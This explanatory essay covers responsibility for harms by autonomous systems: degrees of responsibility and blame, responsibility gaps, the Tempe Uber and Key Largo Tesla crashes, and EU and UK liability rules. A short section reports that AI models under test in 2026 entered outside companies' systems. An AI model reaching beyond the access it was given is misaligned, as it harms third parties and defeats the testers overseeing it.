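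If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. If five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the other six could then have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the candidate's six voters could have reversed the result alone. Then k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1, while the five who voted against the candidate have a degree of 0.

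The same calculation works for two kinds of accident in the pharmacy. In the first, a robot delivers two medicines, each at ten times the right dose, one because of the manufacturer's mistake and the other because of the hospital's. The patient swallows them together, and either overdose alone would have caused the same injury. The injury would depend on either mistake only if the other had not been made, so k is 1 and each mistake gets 1/2.

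In the second accident, the robot proposes a substitute to which the patient is allergic. The software should block it, the pharmacist should reject it and the nurse should notice it at the bedside, but all three safeguards fail. If any one of them had worked, it would have prevented the injury without any other change, so k is 0 for each failure and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

| Case | k | Degree for each cause | Number of these causes | Sum |
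|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11 | About 1.83 |
| Vote won 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Two defects, either of which is enough | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Three safeguards that all had to fail | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The degrees of responsibility can't be used to divide up damages because, as the sums in the last column show, they can add up to more than 1. If the patient's damage is €100,000, dividing it this way among the three failed safeguards would give her €300,000. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, although both lie between 0 and 1.

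A party's degree of responsibility can also fall because another party made a similar mistake, which seems unfair. If the manufacturer alone had got a dose wrong, its degree would have been 1. It drops to 1/2 when the hospital also gets a dose wrong, though the manufacturer was just as careless. Chockler and Halpern point out that American law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

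Another limit is that the number depends on how someone models the events, so two experts who agree on every fact could give a court different numbers. In the paper's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw gets 0, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's throw gets 1 if the model allows for a case in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the model rules this out because his aim is perfect.

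Engineers can use the measure before anything goes wrong. If all three safeguards work and each would be enough to protect the patient, each has a degree of 1/3 for keeping her safe, and the hospital could lose any two without an injury. If one safeguard has a degree of 1, her safety depends entirely on it.

Responsibility in this sense is also separate from blame. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and nine hold blanks, but nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what they knew when they fired. The calculation multiplies the probability of each situation the person considered possible by their degree of responsibility in it, then adds up the results.

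The pharmacist in the second accident had a degree of responsibility of 1. If she had good reason to think that only one substitute in 1,000 was harmful, and that the nurse would not catch a harmful one, her degree of blame for approving it was 1/1,000. If her screen showed a clear allergy warning that she didn't read, a lawyer would argue that her blame should be calculated from what she should have known, and it would be close to 1. The calculation shows where the two sides disagree, but it cannot determine what she should have known.

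Even this leaves out intentions and alternatives, so it is not moral blame in the full sense. Chockler and Halpern note that President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether he acted wrongly, we also have to ask what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

### Did somebody accept the risk?

The simplest reply to Matthias is that people who put an unpredictable machine into use are responsible for doing so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who puts a car on public roads although she knows nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. She couldn't foresee the particular crash, but she could have kept the car off the road. The same goes for a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians.

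The blame calculation supports this reply. If the learning robot packs an unsuitable substitute once in 10,000 orders, as in the earlier example, a pharmacist who starts it for one order has a degree of blame of at most 1/10,000. The managers who decided to use it for a year should have expected about 36 such errors, so they could be practically certain that some patient would get the wrong medicine.

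The managers still made a good choice if pharmacists without the robot would have sent 100 unsuitable substitutes in the same year. The patients harmed by the robot would then have a claim to compensation, but no reason to blame the managers. The reply therefore closes the responsibility gap only where someone took an unreasonable risk, because nobody deserves blame for a harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care.

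Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, accept some gaps in responsibility. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and people tolerate this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and minimised it for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they doubt that anyone yet knows what proper precautions are for AI. They also worry that a standard of "technically feasible" would let engineers decide, and engineers might honestly conclude that they had done enough. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider reasonable. Their objection concerns who should set the standard and doesn't show that a reasonable one is impossible.

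### Several gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has gone wrong by treating the responsibility gap as a single problem. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Making sure that someone understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for it |
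| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to her patient | Training users in how the system works and what their own role is |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | An agency that relies on a contractor's secret software | Keeping officials able to explain the system, instead of leaving this to the contractor |
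| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | A manager who considers only a product's technical benefits | Professional education, and time and support to act on concerns |

The distinction explains why technical fixes often fall short. Software that shows how it reached a result could help the doctor talk to her patient. But if experts need a month to interpret the software's records after a car crash, nobody could have used them to prevent the crash. Blame also does not always require an explanation of the software. The manager who put an unpredictable car on the road is to blame because she knew she could not explain or predict its behaviour.

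The fourth gap, in active responsibility, differs from the others because the person who causes it may also be to blame for the accident. A manager who ignores the harm her product may do fails in a duty, and she deserves blame if she should have known better. This gap matters mainly because better habits among engineers and managers would prevent some accidents.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) describes the current concept of a responsibility gap as defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. For a hospital or a court, which scheme is best matters less than whether people say what they are missing. A family may want to know why the robot chose a certain medicine, or may need money to pay for care, and neither can replace the other.

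### Taking responsibility in advance

Another reply is that people can take on responsibility before anything happens. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague accept that medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect creates responsibility gaps, and that these gaps cause serious moral problems. They propose that the parties involved should volunteer to take some moral responsibility, even for errors that are not strictly their fault, and they consider using such systems in healthcare permissible if the parties do so.

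Such an arrangement is familiar. Parents often apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they could not have prevented it. Matthias himself thinks that people accept responsibility for what an ordinary machine does by starting it according to its manual. Before it starts using the learning robot, a hospital could announce that its chief pharmacist will investigate every injury and explain it to the family, and that the hospital will pay without asking the family to prove fault.

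This proposal works well for explanation and compensation. It also helps with the problem of many hands, because the chief pharmacist would have a reason to find out beforehand what the manufacturer and her own staff had each assumed. But volunteering for punishment does not make someone deserve it, so the proposal does not fill Danaher's retribution gap.

Voluntary responsibility can also be unfair if the volunteer had little choice. Suppose a junior pharmacist must sign a statement each evening accepting responsibility for the robot's overnight work, or lose her job. The signed statement would make her a moral crumple zone. To avoid this, whoever accepts responsibility should have the authority to stop or limit the robot and the money to compensate people it injures. In most hospitals, that would be the management.

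### Should the robot be the one who pays?

A more radical way to assign responsibility in advance is to give it to the robot. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

Treating a robot as a legal person has a precedent, because the law already treats companies as persons. A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, though it has no mind or body of its own, so a robot's lack of consciousness does not by itself rule out legal personhood. The main advantage would be that victims, such as patients, could claim from the robot without finding out whether the designer, the hospital or someone who taught the learning system had made the mistake.

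But a robot can pay only if someone has given it money. The manufacturer and the hospital would have to provide the funds or buy insurance, so people would still bear the cost. Legislators could get the same result by requiring the hospital to insure the robot, without having to decide which robots count as persons.

Giving robots legal personhood could leave victims worse off. Suppose a patient can claim only from the robot, whose fund holds €40,000. A patient with €100,000 of damage would have to cover the other €60,000 herself, while the manufacturer that caused the defect kept its profits. Once the manufacturer had paid a fixed contribution to the fund, it would also save nothing by preventing the next injury, unless contributions rose with the number of accidents. The law could avoid both problems by keeping the manufacturer and the hospital liable for whatever the fund did not cover,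 but then the robot's legal status would add very little.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object more broadly to electronic personhood and other schemes that pay victims without finding fault. Such schemes may draw attention away from people who could have prevented the harm, and a rich company may treat the payments as an ordinary cost. This is a reason to investigate accidents even after the victim is paid, though she shouldn't have to wait for the investigation to get her money. An insurer could pay the patient within weeks, and the hospital and the manufacturer would still have to explain why the robot packed that medicine and what they had changed since.

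## How has responsibility been divided in real cases?

Prosecutors and juries, unlike insurers, have to decide whom to hold responsible. In Tempe, Arizona, investigators traced a death to failures by a company, a state agency and the operator of a test car, but only the operator has been convicted of a crime. In Key Largo, Florida, a jury assigned a driver and a carmaker each a percentage of the fault for another death.

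### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

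| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds | Reclassifies her, including as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicts her path correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
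| About 1 second | Relies on the operator to act | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Car is travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

People at Uber had made the decisions behind the software's behaviour. Their design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, according to the investigation report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. A car that brakes hard loses roughly 15 mph each second, so braking at that point might have made the impact much slower. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have been a second safeguard, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

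The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a system that usually works, and had recently removed the second operator who shared the work. The company could check camera recordings to see whether operators watched the road, but it rarely did.

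The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame when it names a probable cause. All six of its recommendations went to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

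In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

The conviction is defensible. The operator could have put her phone away, so she only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The overall result is harder to defend, since the people who removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's automatic braking faced no charges. Prosecutors usually have to prove one person's act and state of mind, which is easier with a video of someone looking at her phone than with design and staffing decisions that several managers made over months.

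### Shares of fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on, a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

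The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not apply the emergency brakes, and the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled them. McGee admitted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

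Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane country road. Tesla also had records showing that the system had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue with Autopilot on. The system had already locked him out once on the day of the crash.

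In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). DW puts total compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, so his 67% only reduced what Tesla owed in compensation.

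A jury's shares of fault must add up to 100%, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, and no formula produces them. Their effect also depends on who was hurt. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, a finding that he was 67% at fault would have left him with nothing in most American states, as Marquette's article explains. The same defect could therefore cost Tesla tens of millions of dollars if it hurts someone else, but nothing if it hurts only a driver found mostly at fault. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

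The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers better, and designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the technical knowledge of the time, so Tesla's claim about 2019 cars is important for the complaint about braking. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating.

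Tesla's claim that McGee was the sole cause is less convincing on driver monitoring. Tesla had records of this driver repeatedly ignoring the warnings and getting around the lockout, so it did not need to predict what drivers in general might do. It is uncertain whether a stricter lockout would have changed his behaviour that evening, but a jury could reasonably conclude that it more likely than not would have.

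Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, Fortune (2025) reports. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, declined to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking a federal appeals court to set the verdict aside. The amount could also fall without a new trial. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it actually owes, or about $128 million on the jury's figures.

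In the appeal, a manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for their customers' recklessness (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both could be right about different precautions, because only McGee could keep his eyes on the road and only Tesla could restrict where Autopilot worked. A rule that put the whole loss on either of them would give the other less reason to be careful.

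### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the best evidence of what the Tesla had detected. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a data package that engineers can use to make a video of what the system detected and planned. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete package, although the package had been on its servers all along.

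In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them in storage. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs searched a copy of one computer's contents and within minutes found the data package, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Judge Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay the plaintiffs what they had spent recovering it.

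The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 180 feet of hard braking, so a car that first reacted at 170 feet would probably still have hit the Tahoe, though far more slowly. The plaintiffs argued that the radar data put the first detection at over 350 feet, which would have left room to stop. The detection distance helps determine whether better software could have prevented the collision, and nobody could have estimated it from McGee's memory or the wreckage.

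Both sides said the recovered data helped them. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had detected the danger and given no warning. The data showed what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide what a reasonable carmaker would have designed the car to do. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. If so, future victims will depend even more on a legal right to see the data.

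### AI tests that reached outside companies

In 2026, AI models entered the systems of outside companies during tests. CNN reported in August that Meta blamed one such incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular, its testing partner. A similar case involving Google followed. Blaming a misconfiguration shifts attention from the model to the people who set up the test. Although the model may have chosen the step that took it into another company's system, people decided what it could reach and could have restricted its connections or stopped the run.

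COMEST's list is hard to apply here. The developer is both the designer and the manufacturer, but there is no seller if the model is still being tested. The testing firm resembles a user, though its job is to find out what could go wrong before ordinary users get access. The list has no category for the affected company.

A developer that hands a model to a testing firm should tell the firm what the model can do and how it has misbehaved before. The developer should also check the firm's safeguards itself, because it knows the model best and decides whether the test goes ahead. The testing firm should provide a sealed environment, test the seal before the real test begins, and have someone ready who can stop the run in time. A contract can specify these tasks and who pays if one goes wrong.

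The affected company did not sign that contract, so the contract's terms should not limit what it can claim. It is in much the same position as Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in a road test. It is owed prompt notice, a full record of what the model read or changed, and the cost of repairs. It has its own duty to protect its customers' data and warn them of any breach, but weak security does not excuse the developer or the tester.

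Meta may therefore still be responsible even if its explanation is correct. If the testing firm chose the wrong setting, Meta's responsibility would depend on whether it had checked the settings or had good reason to trust the firm with them. The affected company shouldn't have to wait for that to be settled. It could recover its costs from either Meta or the testing firm, and the contract between those two could then determine how they divide those costs.

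### The EU's rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) would change several steps of a case like *Benavides*. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the previous rules still cover older products.

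An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The first and third points are difficult when the evidence sits on the manufacturer's servers, so the directive makes them easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
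- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence.

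For a pharmacy robot that learns, the directive partly closes the gap that Matthias described. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is supposed to remain liable for the harm it causes. A patient injured by a substitute that the robot had learned to pack could claim from the manufacturer even though no programmer had predicted that choice.

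The directive also covers damage to which several parties contributed, which COMEST's list does not address. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from either. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because someone else's conduct contributed. If *Benavides* had been an EU case with the same damages and a finding that the car was defective, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million in compensation and would then have had to pursue McGee for his part. But the directive provides no punitive damages, so the total would have been lower than the $243 million in Florida.

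Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI model entered would have to rely on national law. The directive doesn't cover damage to property or data that people use only for professional purposes. It applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers, and does not make a hospital liable for staffing the robot badly.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who have to prove fault, including in claims against users. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive therefore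 helps patients with claims against the manufacturer, but a patient who blames the hospital for ignoring the robot's warnings still depends on national rules of proof.

### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for a self-driving car before it goes on the road. The company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, becomes the car's "authorised self-driving entity" and answers to the regulator for how the car drives. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it.

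The Act calls the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, she can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and passengers' seat belts. If the car prompts her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving once the notice period ends. The length of that period will matter a great deal, because some people in takeover experiments took far longer than average to take control.

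The entity is not convicted of dangerous driving in her place. The regulator can fine it, order changes or withdraw the authorisation, and withholding safety information from the authorities is a crime. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer of an automated car compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act would not have protected the operator in Tempe or McGee. She was supervising a prototype, and he was using driver assistance that required his attention, so neither car could have counted as self-driving. The reform protects people who are allowed to stop watching, so those who must supervise a machine that seldom needs them can still be blamed. The Act does address one complaint in *Benavides* by restricting marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car can drive itself. A court would have to decide whether a name such as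 "Autopilot" falls under that restriction.

### How far a list of parties goes

The table compares COMEST's list with what happened in the two crashes:

| Party | Tempe | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Uber, whose safety failings the NTSB counted as contributing factors; no charges | Tesla, 33% of the fault |
| Manufacturer | Volvo; the NTSB found no mechanical defect | Tesla |
| Seller | None, because Uber was testing the car | Tesla |
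| User | Uber, which ran the tests, and its operator, who has a conviction | McGee, 67% of the fault |
| State | Arizona, whose weak oversight was a contributing factor | No share |

In the Tempe case, "user" covers both Uber, which planned the tests, and the employee it put in the car, although Uber had far more control over the risk. In the Key Largo case, Tesla fills three of the five roles, so dividing fault equally among the roles would have assigned it three-fifths of the fault regardless of the evidence.

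The list also omits the people who were hurt, though the NTSB counted Herzberg's own conduct as a factor. The city of Tempe is missing too, unless "the State" includes local government. The median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. The NTSB did not name the path as a cause, but someone reviewing the test route beforehand could have noticed that it encouraged people to cross there.

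COMEST's list of five parties would have helped with such a review. Someone at Uber going through it would have had to ask who would brake in the last second, who would check on the operator and whether Arizona had examined the plan. An organisation could have fixed the problem behind each question.

After a death, the outcome depends much more on what people can prove. The best public account of the Tempe crash is the NTSB's, but federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The rule may make companies more willing to cooperate with investigators, but victims have to prove the same facts again from the original records. In Key Largo, the most important record survived partly because the police had kept two computers in storage for five years.

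A hospital that buys the learning pharmacy robot can deal with much of this in the contract. The contract should require the manufacturer to keep the robot's records at least until the deadline for a patient to bring a claim has passed. The hospital should hold a second copy, so that neither party controls the only copy. If national law doesn't give patients a right to see the records, the contract can do so only if the hospital and the manufacturer promise it to patients as well as to each other.
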